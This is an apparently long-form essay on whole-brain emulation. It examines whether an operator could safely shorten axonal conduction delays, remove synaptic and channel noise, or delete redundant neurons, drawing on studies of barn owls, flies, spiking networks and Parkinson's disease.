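Many real rhythms depend less on axons than this. In Izhikevich's network, gamma rhythms of about 40 cycles a second arise when excitatory neurons set off inhibitory ones, which briefly silence the network. The rhythm also depends on how long that inhibition takes to wear off, which shortening the axons would not change. But delays would still determine when in the cycle a signal from elsewhere arrives. At 40 cycles a second, a 12.5-millisecond delay makes a signal arrive half a cycle later, perhaps when inhibition is strong. A signal delayed by only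 2.5 milliseconds would arrive a tenth of a cycle later and might have a much larger effect.

Brain rhythms often have similar frequencies in species with very different brain sizes. *Scaling in Colloidal and Biological Networks* attributes this partly to the thicker, better insulated axons of larger brains, which offset the greater distances. A mouse's short axons would allow faster rhythms if distance were the only limit, so the similar frequencies suggest that something else determines the frequency and conduction delays have to be compatible with it.

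### Delays that carry information

Barn owls, which can catch mice in the dark by sound, are a clear example of how a delay can be useful. A sound from the right reaches the right ear slightly before the left. In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress suggested that a brain could measure this difference with axons of different lengths, and Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi later found such an arrangement in the owl's brainstem.

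Suppose a sound reaches an owl's right ear 100 microseconds before its left. A neuron whose input from the right ear takes 100 microseconds longer than its input from the left will receive both signals at once, which is when it responds most strongly. Neurons with other differences in delay respond most strongly to sounds from other directions, so the owl can tell where a sound came from by which neurons are most active.

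If an operator halved all these delays, the same neuron would respond best to a difference of 50 microseconds. The rest of the brain would still treat its activity as the sign of a 100-microsecond difference, and the owl would strike too far to the side. With no delays, every neuron would respond best to sounds from straight ahead. The delays are useful because they match the speed of sound and the width of the owl's head, and running the brain on a computer changes neither. Researchers disagree about how much mammals rely on the same arrangement, so a human emulation might be less sensitive to this change.

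Delays might also let the brain store more patterns. In an example from Izhikevich, three neurons send signals to two others, X and Y. The delays from the first, second and third neurons are 1, 5 and 9 milliseconds to X, and 8, 5 and 1 milliseconds to Y. If the third neuron fires at 0 milliseconds, the second at 4 and the first at 8, all three spikes reach X together. If the first fires at 0 milliseconds, the second at 3 and the third at 7, the spikes reach Y together. If every delay were 1 millisecond, both X and Y would respond best when the three neurons fired at the same time, and neither could detect the order in which they fired.

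Izhikevich called a set of neurons that fires in such a sequence a polychronous group. He gave his 1,000 neurons random delays of 1 to 20 milliseconds and let spike-timing-dependent plasticity adjust the synapses. Over 5,000 groups formed, and each neuron belonged to 131 of them on average. When he repeatedly stimulated the same 40 neurons in one order or the reverse, 15 new groups formed for one order and 10 for the other. He suggested that such groups could represent memories.

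This is possible in a model, but nobody has shown that people store memories this way. Most of the groups were short-lived, and only 471 lasted the whole 24 hours. Activity in those groups accounted for less than 4% of an average neuron's spikes. Izhikevich also takes the precision of real delays as evidence that timing matters. Delays between cortical neurons range from 0.1 to 44 milliseconds, but for any one pair they vary by less than a millisecond. That argument is weaker, because an axon whose length and width stay the same would have a consistent delay whether or not the brain used it.

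Doubling several of the model's other parameters changed the number of groups but did not eliminate them. A brain with shorter delays would probably form groups too, but they would be different. If a person's memories depended on the original groups, the new ones would not be a substitute.

### Myelin that changes with use

Conduction speeds change during life, which suggests that the brain adjusts at least some of them to its needs. Myelin-producing cells respond to neural activity, and *Adaptive conduction delays and phase locking in spiking Haken Lighthouse networks* reports that more active axons generally conduct faster.

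*Axonal neurotransmitter release in the regulation of myelination* describes experiments that link these changes to behaviour. When Gibson's team stimulated the motor cortex on one side of the brain, the myelin there thickened and the animals moved the corresponding limb better. Blocking the change in myelin prevented the improvement. In other research, sounds thickened the myelin on active axons in the hearing system. Earplugs prevented this and made animals worse at processing the timing of sounds, though the lack of sound could also have impaired their hearing in other ways.

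The motor experiment is good evidence that changes in myelin matter, but it doesn't show whether the animals improved because their signals arrived at the right time or just because they arrived sooner. If sooner is generally better, and brains limit fast conduction to busy axons to save space and energy, an emulation might benefit from shorter delays everywhere. But if each delay has a best value, shortening them all would do harm. An emulation that includes the rules for changing myelin might also respond to the operator's changes by altering its delays further.

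### Artificial networks with learned delays

Researchers can test the value of delays more directly in artificial spiking networks. In *Extending Spike-Timing Dependent Plasticity to Learning Synaptic Delays*, Dominijanni, Ororbia and Regan (2025) let a network adjust its delays as well as its synaptic strengths. The network classified its inputs better than one without delays. *Combining Convolution and Delay Learning in Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) reports that learnable delays greatly improve how spiking networks process signals that unfold over time. Its hypothesis is that delays help most on connections that feed activity back into the same network, because the activity can then keep itself going.

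A network with learned delays may outperform one without delays because its delays vary, because they are well chosen, or both. Queant, Rançon and colleagues (2025), in *DelRec*, separated these effects by also testing networks with fixed random delays. One task had two possible answers and required the network to combine information from a whole sequence of actions. The network scored 56.5% without additional delays, 82.7% with random ones and 85.7% with learned ones, so random delays provided about 90% of the improvement. When networks had to recognise spoken commands, learning the delays raised accuracy only from 82.1% with random delays to 82.4%. Queant and colleagues describe their gains from learning delays as relatively modest.

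A network evidently benefits from having a range of delays. Which connection has which delay often matters little before training, but it matters much more afterwards. Queant and colleagues took trained networks, kept the synaptic strengths fixed, and shuffled the delays among neurons in one layer at a time. Each layer still had the same collection of delays, but accuracy fell substantially when they shuffled either of the first two layers. Shuffling the third reduced accuracy by less than about 2%.

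Accuracy also fell in the networks whose delays had been random from the start. Those delays had not been selected for the task, but the synaptic strengths had adapted to them during training. A human brain could have adapted to its delays in the same way. An axon might be slow only because the skull had no room for a thicker one, but the neurons that receive its signals might still depend on the delay. This is the main reason to be cautious about shortening delays, even those that evolution would have shortened if it could.

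*Exploiting heterogeneous delays for efficient computation in low-bit neural networks* (2025) comes closer to what an operator would do, because it covers networks that had some of their delays removed after training. Setting short delays to zero had little effect, but doing the same to just the two longest reduced accuracy on spoken commands to below 17%, and removing the longest tenth reduced it to about 10%. Removing delays made almost no difference to gesture recognition. Even with no delays, the networks kept some ability on every task, because the number of spikes still carried information.

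The two sets of results differ on short delays. Shuffling the shortest delays in the networks of Queant and colleagues did about as much harm as shuffling the longest. An operator therefore cannot reliably tell from a delay's length whether it is safe to change, and would need to test each pathway on the tasks it serves.

### Delays the brain merely tolerates

Some delays seem to be a drawback that the brain has adapted to. In the thin parallel fibres of the cerebellum, for example, conduction times can vary by milliseconds and each spike takes a lot of energy, so saving space is a plausible reason for their thinness. Wang and colleagues suggest that unmyelinated axons may carry information mainly in their firing rates, because their timing is too imprecise for much else. If a neuron averages its inputs over 100 milliseconds, receiving them all 5 milliseconds sooner should barely change the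 average.

Differences between individuals also suggest that brains tolerate some variation in delays. *Axonal structure-function relationships across experimental modalities* reports the time rats took to respond to a signal from the opposite hemisphere. The standard deviation was 0.26 milliseconds within one animal and 1.49 milliseconds between animals. Small differences in electrode position may explain part of the variation between animals. If the rest is real, a healthy rat's brain can work with any of several delays. But each rat grew up with its own delays, so this variation doesn't show that an adult rat could swap them for another rat's without harm.

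### Which delays an operator could shorten

An operator could avoid many of these problems by keeping the differences between delays the same. In the example with neuron X, the delays are 1, 5 and 9 milliseconds. Subtracting 1 millisecond from each still lets all three spikes arrive together, a millisecond sooner. Halving each delay would make the spikes arrive at 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5 milliseconds, and X might not fire.

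X then fires a millisecond earlier than before, so the neurons it sends signals to may need adjusting too. In general, suppose the operator wants neuron *i* to fire *s_i* milliseconds earlier and neuron *j* to fire *s_j* milliseconds earlier. To keep every spike arriving at the same time relative to the receiving neuron's other inputs and its own firing, the delay *d* from *i* to *j* has to become

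*d + s_i − s_j*.

This rule preserves the timing that spike-timing-dependent plasticity depends on, but it cannot shorten the total delay around a loop. If two regions each take 10 milliseconds to signal to the other, a round trip takes 20. To make the second region fire 3 milliseconds earlier, the operator shortens the delay to it to 7 milliseconds but has to lengthen the delay back to 13, so the round trip still takes 20. Since most regions of the cortex send signals back to regions that signal to them, this method cannot remove most of the delay inside the brain.

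Shortening delays works better for pathways that run mainly one way, such as those from the eyes to the brain and from the brain to the muscles. These pathways also form a loop through the body and the world, because a person feels and sees the results of each movement. But people already adjust to changes in that loop, for example as their limbs grow. The operator could subtract the same delay from every fibre in a pathway and let the emulation practise its movements again. Pathways that compare the exact arrival times of sounds should keep the differences in delay between their fibres.

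Removing conduction delays would have only a small benefit. A signal that travels one metre at 50 metres a second takes 20 milliseconds, so removing that whole delay would make someone who normally reacts in 250 milliseconds 8% quicker. Running the entire emulation 10% faster would save slightly more time and require no retuning inside the brain. A uniform speed-up is therefore better for someone who only wants quicker thought, as long as the hardware can manage it.

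Shorter delays could still let distant regions cooperate on tasks that now have to stay within one region, which a uniform speed-up cannot do. If signals between the hemispheres took 5 milliseconds instead of 25, ten round trips would take 100 milliseconds of the brain's own time instead of 500, plus the time the neurons need to respond. For this, the operator would have to change the loops themselves and retune the synaptic strengths, the learning rule and any rhythms that depend on the old delays.

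Artificial networks suggest that such retuning is possible in principle. Queant and colleagues trained networks by adjusting delays and synaptic strengths together, with a penalty on long delays. To reach a given accuracy, these networks needed a shorter maximum delay than networks with fixed random delays. But the networks with adjustable delays were learning a task for the first time and had no earlier memories to protect. In an emulated person, similar retraining could preserve a skill on average while changing what particular neurons' spikes signal to other neurons.

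The computer also affects which delays are worth shortening. A program has to store each spike until it arrives, so long delays take more memory, whereas in a brain fast connections take more space. But long delays between chips can let the chips communicate less often. If every spike between two chips takes at least 5 milliseconds of brain time to arrive, the chips can exchange spikes in batches every 5 milliseconds. If some take only a tenth of a millisecond, the chips have to communicate fifty times as often. Shortening the delays between distant regions could therefore slow down the whole emulation.

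## Noise in neurons and synapses

A neuron that receives the same input twice rarely responds in exactly the same way. Part of the difference is noise, meaning random disturbance that carries no information. Much of it comes from the random movements of molecules, and an operator could easily remove it from an emulation. But some researchers think it helps the brain detect faint signals, explore, learn and represent uncertainty.

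### Random molecules and changing brain states

The membrane of a neuron contains channels, tiny pores that let charged atoms through. Voltage makes a channel more or less likely to open, but the exact moment is random. White, Rubinstein and Kay, in *Channel noise in neurons*, give the size of the resulting fluctuations. If *N* channels are each open with probability *p*, the standard deviation of the current, as a fraction of its average, is

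*√[(1 − p)/(Np)]*.

If half the channels are open, the current varies by about 10% with 100 channels and by 1% with 10,000. But few channels are open when a neuron is reaching its firing threshold. If only 1% of the 10,000 are open, the variation is about 10% again, so even a neuron with many channels cannot time its spikes perfectly.

Synapses add more noise. They often fail to release transmitter, and when a spike does release a packet of about 2,000 molecules, the response varies because packets differ in size, open at different places and spread their contents at random. The standard deviation of the response is typically more than 20% of its average. Some of this variation starts in the axon. *Axonal noise as a source of synaptic variability* estimates that noise in axons 0.2 micrometres wide can explain half the variability at synapses in the cerebellum.

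A network's responses would vary even if its parts were perfectly reliable, because the network is in a different state each time a stimulus arrives. *Whole-brain neural substrates of behavioral variability in the larval zebrafish* reports that the largest variations in young fish's responses to the same image correlated with how vigorously the fish moved their tails, though the neurons as a group still represented the image faithfully. Faulty reasoning can also look like noise. Someone who judges distance by a slightly wrong rule will give answers that vary with irrelevant details of the scene, and more reliable neurons would not correct the rule.

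Only channel noise and unreliable neurotransmitter release come directly from small components, so an emulation without either would still behave differently from one occasion to the next. Its builders might also mistake one source of variability for another. For example, if they recorded a fish's visual neurons but not its tail, they might treat the effect of movement as random noise. The emulation would then have too much noise and lack the real effect of movement on vision.

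### The thinnest usable axon

A single channel has more effect in a thin axon, because the current it lets in has less room to spread. If the channel stays open long enough, it can set off a spike that no other neuron caused. In 2005 Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin simulated how often this happens in axons of different widths. BioNumbers' *Diameter of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear* quotes their result that false spikes start to exceed one every 50 seconds at a width of 0.15 to 0.3 micrometres, depending on the type of axon.

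Axons thinner than about 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres are useless for communication because channel noise triggers false spikes too often. The thinnest known axons are about this wide. Channel noise therefore limits how many axons can fit in a skull.

Slightly thicker axons work, but imperfectly. *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* (Faisal and Laughlin, 2007) modelled one 0.2 micrometres wide, like many of the cerebellum's parallel fibres. This axon produced about one false spike a second. Fewer than 1% of real spikes failed to arrive, but spike timing became less precise, with its standard deviation rising from 0.38 milliseconds at the start to about 0.6 after two millimetres. The information per spike fell from about 3.5 bits to 2.6. Axons wider than 0.5 micrometres were reliable. Thin axons are hard to record from, so this evidence comes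 from simulations, but the same effects appeared in models of squid and rodent axons, which have different channels and work at very different temperatures.

An emulated axon takes up no space, so the emulation's operator could remove the false spikes and the variation in timing while keeping the average delay. The receiving neurons might then need retuning. If a neuron receives input from 1,000 axons that each produce one false spike a second, its threshold may be set for a constant background of 1,000 extra spikes a second, and it might fire too rarely without them.

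### The cost of precision

A brain can reduce noise by averaging. Suppose *N* neurons carry the same signal, each with independent noise of standard deviation *σ*. Adding their outputs multiplies the signal by *N* but the noise only by *√N*, because some of the random errors cancel. The noise in the average is therefore

*σ/√N*.

Halving the noise takes four times as many neurons, and reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. The extra neurons need energy and space, although they may also serve as spares if others die.

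Averaging works less well when the neurons share some of their noise. If the correlation between any two is *c*, the noise in the average is

*σ√[1/N + c(1 − 1/N)]*.

If the noise in different neurons has a correlation of 0.1, averaging 100 neurons reduces the noise to 33% of its original level instead of 10%, and averaging more neurons can't reduce it below 32%. An operator could avoid this limit by removing the noise at its source.

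In *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007) measured how much energy real neurons use to produce better signals. They recorded from the same type of light-sensing cell in four species of fly while repeating a flickering light. They took the average response as the signal and the deviations from it as the noise. They estimated each cell's energy use from the currents its pumps had to reverse.

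In bright light, the cells carried about 200 bits a second in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, 510 in its relative *D. virilis*, 955 in a blowfly and 1,130 in a fleshfly. The blowfly and fleshfly cells carried about five times as much information as those of *D. melanogaster* but used about 25 times as much energy, or roughly five times as much per bit. Across the four species, energy use rose approximately as the information rate to the power of 1.7. By that estimate, doubling the rate would take 3.2 times as much energy, but four species are too few to determine the exponent precisely.

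Some of this energy went into making the cells faster. The fleshfly's cells carried almost half their information in flickers of 100 to 300 cycles a second, which were mostly too fast for *D. melanogaster*. Within a single cell, the energy used per bit fell as the light got brighter, because staying ready to respond takes about a fifth of the cell's maximum energy use. The comparison between species still suggests that energy limits how well flies see, and the loss of visual precision in underfed mice suggests the same for mice.

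In very dim light, all four species carried information at almost the same rate. Light arrives as separate photons at random moments, so if a cell receives 100 on average, the actual number typically varies by about 10. A computer cannot remove this noise, so an emulation that sees through a camera would have it too.

Reliable synapses are also costly. Malkin, O'Donnell and colleagues (2024), in *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses*, estimated how four biological costs increase as a synapse's response becomes less variable:

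| Source of the cost | Increase when the standard deviation halves |
|---|---|
| Pumping out the calcium that triggers release | 1.4 times |
| Maintaining the membranes of more, smaller packets | 1.6 times |
| Maintaining the filaments that hold the packets | 2.5 times |
| Moving packets to the release sites | 4 times |

Nobody knows how much each contributes to the total. *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance* (Stone, 2026) builds on this work with a model in which synaptic noise is as low as the available energy allows. The model accounts for about 77% of the variation in efficiency measured when researchers changed the strength of certain synapses. But *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* models the energy synapses use to store changes, and finds that less noise can both improve memory and save energy. Energy may therefore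 explain noise in transmission better than noise in memory storage.

Simulating noise takes extra computation in an emulation because the program has to generate random numbers. In an event-driven program, however, noise can also save computation: when a synapse fails to release neurotransmitter, the program doesn't have to update the receiving neuron.

### Weak signals and stochastic resonance

Noise can help a neuron detect a signal that is too weak to make it fire. Researchers call this stochastic resonance. Suppose a neuron fires when its input exceeds 1.0, and a faint sound provides an input of 0.8. Without noise, the neuron never responds. Random noise sometimes raises the total above the threshold, and does so more often when the sound is present. If the noise follows a bell curve, the chance of firing in each brief interval is:

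| Standard deviation of the noise | Sound present | No sound | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 0% | 2 points |
| 0.5 | 34% | 2% | 32 points |
| 1 | 42% | 16% | 26 points |
| 2 | 46% | 31% | 15 points |

The difference is greatest when the noise is about 0.5. With less, the neuron misses most sounds, and with more, it fires too often when there is nothing to hear. Removing all the noise from a neuron with noise of 2 would make it perform worse, but removing three quarters of it would make it perform better. Evidence that some noise is useful therefore does not show that the present amount is best.

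Experiments have found the effect in the sense organs of crayfish, crickets and sharks. Changing the noise that reaches the senses has also helped paddlefish detect the electric fields of their prey and helped people keep their balance. If extra noise helps, the animal's own noise was below the best level for that task.

In the example with the sound, an operator could do even better by lowering the threshold to 0.7 and removing the noise. The neuron would then fire every time the sound is present and never when it is absent. Noise helps here only because the threshold is too high. A fixed threshold is less useful when signals vary in strength, since a noiseless neuron then shows only whether the signal is above it. In a group of noisy neurons, the share that fire also shows how strong the signal is, but noiseless neurons with a range of thresholds could do the same.

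### Exploration and unpredictable choices

Random choices can stop someone from settling too early on a poor option. Suppose one fishing spot gives a catch on 60% of visits and another on 80%, and a newcomer tries each once. There is a 12% chance (0.6 × 0.2) that only the worse spot gives a catch. If the newcomer then always chooses the spot with the higher catch rate so far, they will never return to the better one. Choosing the other spot one time in twenty would eventually reveal the mistake.

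Because of that habit, the newcomer still wastes one visit in twenty on the worse spot after it knows which is better. Unlike constant noise, a deliberate rule that favours rarely tried options could explore widely at first and less later.

Randomness can also make behavior hard to predict, as when an animal flees a predator. *Exploiting noise as a resource for computation and learning* lists unpredictability, creativity and decisions based on probabilities among the proposed benefits of brain noise. An emulation could be just as unpredictable by using a random number generator, unless an opponent had a copy of the emulation and knew which random numbers it would use.

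It is hard to tell useful exploration from imprecise control just by watching an animal. Blowflies turn their heads to follow a moving scene, but how far they turn varies each time. *Relating Neuronal to Behavioral Performance* estimates that the stages after visual processing add considerably more variability than the visual neurons do. This added variability might help the flies, or it might come from imprecise muscles.

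### Learning with unreliable synapses

A learner with many adjustable connections can fit accidental details of its experience and then do badly in new situations. Anything that discourages this is a form of regularisation, and random release can have this effect. Suppose a synapse releases transmitter with probability *p* and has an average strength of *w*. If its input is *x*, the variance it adds to the receiving neuron's total is

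*w²x²(1 − p)/p*.

Because *w* is squared, one strong synapse adds more variance than several weak ones that provide the same average input. For example, with two active inputs of 1, a target output of 1 and a release probability of 0.5, one synapse of strength 1 adds a variance of 1, while two of strength 0.5 add a total of 0.5. Learning that reduces the average squared error will therefore divide the strength between both synapses, and the neuron will depend less on either input.

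AI engineers use a similar method called dropout. They switch off random units while a network is learning, then switch them all on when they use the network. Dropout's success suggests that noise can improve learning without being useful for recall.

Noise can also make up for crude components. *Synaptic Plasticity for Neuromorphic Systems*, an editorial on brain-like hardware, describes a model by Bill and Legenstein in which each synapse has only two possible strengths. Random release gives the synapses graded effects on average. The model learned to recognise handwritten digits well despite large differences between components. An emulation can store graded strengths directly, so it does not need noise for this.

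In *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma*, Schug, Benzing and Steger (2021) tested whether unreliable synapses could save energy across a whole network. They trained three kinds of network to recognise handwritten digits and estimated energy use from the average strength of the synapses. In the first, each synapse learned its own release probability, which rose when learning changed the synapse a lot and fell otherwise. The second had the same fixed probability at every synapse, and the third had no randomness.

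The network with learned probabilities got the most information from a given amount of energy. The network with a fixed probability needed more energy than the one with no randomness. The saving evidently came from concentrating energy on a few important synapses, since random failures alone made the network less efficient.

Schug and colleagues then used release probability to protect memories. They set each synapse's learning rate to

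*η = η₀(1 − p)*,

where *η₀* is the basic rate. A synapse with a release probability of 0.25 learns at 75% of the basic rate, and one at 0.9 learns at only 10%. Probabilities that had risen above a certain level also stayed fixed. The network learned to tell odd from even digits, two digits at a time, and it remembered the first pair better than a network without this protection. But the protection came from slower learning at important synapses. A program could store each synapse's importance as a number and slow its learning in the same way without any random failures.

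Under this rule, an operator who set every release probability to 1 would remove the noise but also reduce every learning rate to zero, so the network could not learn. If the operator also forgot to adjust the synapses' strengths, those that used to release transmitter a quarter of the time would have four times their former average effect.

### Representing uncertainty

Some theories hold that variability helps the brain represent uncertainty. Malkin and colleagues found a possible sign of this while studying energy use. They trained networks to recognise digits, with one penalty for errors and another for making synapses reliable. Accuracy fell as noise increased. At the same total reliability penalty, networks did much better when each synapse could have its own noise level, because they could make the most important synapses the most precise.

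In the trained networks, less variable synapses tended to receive more frequent input and to change less during learning. Experiments have found similar patterns in real synapses. These patterns would also appear if each synapse used Bayesian inference, which updates beliefs according to the probability of the evidence. A synapse with a lot of evidence about its correct strength would vary little and learn slowly. Malkin and colleagues conclude that evolution may have arrived at a form of Bayesian inference by saving energy, or that energy-saving synapses may only look as if they use it. Removing the noise could erase a record of how certain each synapse is, but only if synapses do use Bayesian inference.

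Another proposal is that variation in neural activity represents uncertainty by sampling. If a shape in the dark is probably a dog but could be a wolf, the neurons might represent a dog 70% of the time and a wolf 30%. Researchers have not established that brains work this way, but if they do, an operator who reduced the noise in a digital brain could impair its ability to represent uncertainty.

Suppose sight and hearing each locate an object with a typical error of 2 degrees. People tend to give more weight to the more reliable sense, so here they should weight the two equally, which reduces the error to 1.41 degrees. If the visual error comes from noisy neurons, halving it while keeping the weights equal reduces the combined error to 1.12 degrees. Retuning the brain to give sight four times as much weight as hearing would reduce it further, to 0.89 degrees.

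Now suppose the error comes from a blurred image, and the visual neurons vary because they are sampling the places where the object might be. Halving their variability in an emulation would make sight seem twice as accurate as it is, without sharpening the image. If the emulation then gave sight four times as much weight, its combined error would rise to 1.65 degrees, even though it would be more confident in its estimate.

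Variability could also matter in ways other than sampling. *The redemption of noise* (Echeveste and Lengyel, 2018) discusses a 2006 theory in which a group of neurons represents a range of possibilities and their variability is a vital part of the code. If other neurons had learned to interpret signals with a certain amount of noise, they might treat cleaner signals as less certain than they were.

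### Lowering, replaying or switching off the noise

An emulation usually represents noise as a term added to a calculation, or as a random choice about whether a synapse releases transmitter. An operator can reduce the term or set it to zero, and can remove the randomness from release by making each synapse pass on its average effect every time.

Replacing random transmitter release with its average effect can change how often neurons fire, even though the average input stays the same. A neuron might have 100 equally strong synapses, each with a 25% chance of releasing transmitter when a spike arrives. If spikes reach them all at once, 25 synapses release transmitter on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3. A neuron that needs 30 releases to fire will do so about 15% of the time, and one that needs 20 will fire about 90% of the time. If every synapse instead passes on a quarter of its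 full effect, the input always equals 25 releases, so the first neuron never fires and the second always does. An operator would have to retune the thresholds, and might still lose the gradual change in firing probability as input changes.

An operator can also replay the noise. Random number generators usually follow a formula that gives the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. With the same seed, saved state and input, an emulation should do the same thing twice, provided the chips perform their arithmetic in the same order.

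Being able to replay the same noise would help with testing. Suppose noise makes a memory score vary by 10 points from run to run, and a change to the emulation raises it by 1 point. With fresh noise each time, an operator would need about 800 runs of each version to measure the difference to within a point. Using the same noise for both versions could greatly reduce the number of runs, as long as each synapse gets the same random numbers at the same moments. The benefit shrinks if the change soon makes activity in the two versions diverge. The operator would also have to repeat the test with several seeds, in case the change helped only with one sequence of random numbers.

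Sensory circuits are probably the best place to begin reducing noise, because operators can compare an emulation's judgements with the correct answers. They would still have to test whether the emulation can make fine distinctions. Parnas and colleagues report that about 5% to 10% of a fly's Kenyon cells respond reliably to an odour, while about 20% respond only some of the time. The unreliable cells may help flies distinguish very similar odours, which activate sets of reliable cells that overlap too much. Without noise, many of the unreliable cells would either always respond or never respond, and the information they provide about the odour could be lost.

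Less noise would probably make an emulation's individual memories more accurate, but the emulation might also learn more accidental details and generalise less well. Engineers can use dropout while training a network and switch it off afterwards, but a person learns and remembers at the same time. An operator could keep random neurotransmitter release in the calculations that change synapses while removing it from the signals that drive behaviour, though nobody has tested this in anything like a human brain.

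Choices would probably become more consistent. In a common model of choice, the probability of taking the preferred option is

*1/(1 + e^(−d/τ))*,

where *d* is the strength of the preference and *τ* is the amount of noise. If both are 1, a person takes the preferred option 73% of the time. Halving the noise raises this to 88%, and removing it makes the choice certain. The real effect could be smaller, because changing moods and circumstances would still alter the preference itself. Someone might welcome fewer careless mistakes at work but miss the occasional impulse to try an unfamiliar dish or take a different route home. A safe change would have to reduce the mistakes without making the person more predictable than they want to be.

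## Protection against injury and infection

Often, many neurons carry the same signal, so a brain can lose some of them and still work. A computer can recover from damage in other ways, so an emulation may not need all of these neurons.

### Spare parts and substitutes

Redundancy, in the strict sense, means having identical parts that do the same job, like the engines of a twin-engine boat. Degeneracy means having different parts that can do the same job, like a boat's sails and oars. Both examples come from *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*. A system shows graceful degradation if it loses function gradually as its parts fail.

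According to *Networked buffering*, degenerate parts do the same job only under some conditions. Removing the oars from a sailing boat on a windy day would make no difference, but the crew would need them when the wind dropped. Pacemaker cells, which *Degeneracy* gives as an example of redundancy, are nearly duplicates. Neurons in the cortex rarely are, because each has its own set of connections.

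One argument for deleting neurons from an emulation is that the brain may have extra ones as insurance against damage. The adult brain replaces few, if any, of the neurons it loses. People lose roughly a tenth of the neurons in their cortex between the ages of 20 and 90, and a blow, an infection or a stroke can kill many more at once. A brain with spare neurons would cope better with these losses. An emulation's neurons don't die, and its operator can restore a backup. Error-correcting memory typically stores 8 extra bits with every 64, which lets the machine repair any single wrong bit. If the extra neurons are only insurance, the operator could delete them and save a lot of computing. Deleting a quarter of the neurons at random would remove about 44% of the synapses between the original neurons, because a synapse disappears if either of its neurons does.

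### Whether injuries could select for spares

Spare neurons affect selection only if they change what happens after an injury. They make no difference to someone who would die anyway or recover anyway. Suppose a fraction *p* of people suffer an injury between these extremes, and having spares saves a fraction *s* of the children they would otherwise have lost the chance to raise. If the extra neurons reduce everyone's reproductive success by a fraction *c*, selection favours them when

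*ps > c*.

If *s* is 0.5 and *c* is 1%, more than 2% of people would have to suffer such an injury. The burden may not be trivial, since a brain that used 10% more energy would raise the body's resting energy use by about 2%.

Nobody knows how common these injuries were. Records of deaths in small-scale societies don't count people who survived with brain damage. Archaeologists have found skulls with healed fractures, so some people survived blows to the head, but the fractures don't show how many neurons these people lost. Ageing affects everyone who lives long enough, but if it removes neurons at a steady rate, the cortex would lose only 3% or 4% of them by the age of 45, by which time most people have had their children.

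Neurons with similar functions often sit close together in the cortex, which is also an odd arrangement if some of them are spares in case of injury. A blow or a stroke usually kills neighbouring neurons together, so spares would be safest far from the neurons they replace.

### Losing a tenth of a population

A brain could tolerate the loss of neurons without having evolved to do so. Suppose 1,000 neurons each signal a quantity whose true value is 100, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 50. The error in their average is 50/√1,000, or about 1.58. If 100 of them die and the next area averages the remaining 900, the error rises to 1.67. It has grown by a factor of

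√(1,000/900) ≈ 1.054,

or about 5%. Losing half the neurons would raise the error by 41%, and losing three quarters would double it.

This population degrades gracefully, but even an uninjured brain needs all 1,000 neurons to reduce noise. Its tolerance of damage could be a by-product of its accuracy. Deleting 100 of these neurons from an emulation would make it slightly less accurate, so they aren't spares. If the operator had already removed the noise at its source, far fewer neurons could carry the signal equally well.

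The calculation also assumes that the next area adjusts to the loss. If that area still divided the total by 1,000, it would get 90 instead of 100, an error about six times as large as the original noise. To avoid this, the next area has to give each surviving neuron more weight, or the surviving neurons have to fire more.

### Compensation without learning

*Optimal compensation for neuron loss* (Barrett, Denève and Machens, 2016) showed how surviving neurons could compensate for lost ones almost instantly. In its simplest example, two neurons inhibit each other and each fires 150 times a second. The next area adds the two rates to get 300. When one neuron dies, it stops inhibiting the other, which then fires 300 times a second, so the total stays the same without any synapse having to change.

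Barrett and colleagues' larger model has 80 excitatory neurons and 20 inhibitory ones. The inhibitory neurons feed back the network's current estimate of the signal, so the voltage of each excitatory neuron reflects the gap between the signal and the estimate. When the gap gets too large, a neuron fires and reduces it. The estimate stayed accurate after they removed three quarters of the excitatory neurons, and after they also removed three quarters of the inhibitory ones.

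Compensation works only up to a limit the researchers call the recovery boundary. A network of 32 neurons that tracked two signals compensated for losing a quarter of them. When the researchers removed half, including every neuron that could represent negative values of the first signal, the network could no longer represent those values but still tracked the second signal well. When they removed neurons at random instead, the network tolerated losing 70% to 80% of them, or 40% to 50% if no neuron could fire more than 80 times a second.

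An operator who deleted neurons a few at a time could therefore see no effect for a long while, and then a sudden failure. The deletions would have drawbacks even before the failure. If half the neurons in a group replace the activity of the whole group, each fires about twice as often, and the group still sends as many spikes to other areas as before. A larger share of the remaining neurons is also active at any moment, which could make the group's memories interfere with each other more.

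Barrett and colleagues compared their models with animal experiments. When researchers silenced the left half of the circuit that holds a goldfish's eyes still, the fish could hold its gaze on the right but not on the left, as the model predicts. When researchers killed one wind-sensing neuron in a cockroach, the others didn't change their firing. The model predicts this too, because these few neurons overlap too little to compensate for a lost one. Cockroaches can be injured too, so their lack of spare neurons in this circuit suggests that the risk of injury alone doesn't produce them.

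When drugs silenced the neurons in a cat's visual cortex that preferred one direction of movement, many other neurons responded more to that direction. Some responded less, which didn't happen in the model. The drugs also acted slowly enough for synapses to have changed, so the experiments can't show that the compensation was instant. Barrett and colleagues leave a strict test to future work.

### Parkinson's disease and life with one hemisphere

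Parkinson's disease kills the neurons that supply dopamine to the striatum, a region that helps to control movement. By the time a person notices trouble moving, about 30% to 70% of these neurons have died, depending on the estimate. Simple chemistry may account for some of this apparent reserve. The amount of dopamine around a neuron depends on how fast nearby axons release it and take it back. If half the axons die, both rates halve, so the average level can stay about the same until the surviving axons are too far apart.

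*Biophysical Modeling of Dopaminergic Denervation Landscapes in the Striatum* tested three possible forms of compensation against three patterns of dopamine loss. In one pattern, only one form kept the average firing of both main types of striatal neuron at a healthy level. In the other two patterns, all three forms worked fairly well for one type of neuron, but none prevented the other type from firing less. Compensation was therefore often partial in the model, and a person could have an altered circuit before any symptoms appear.

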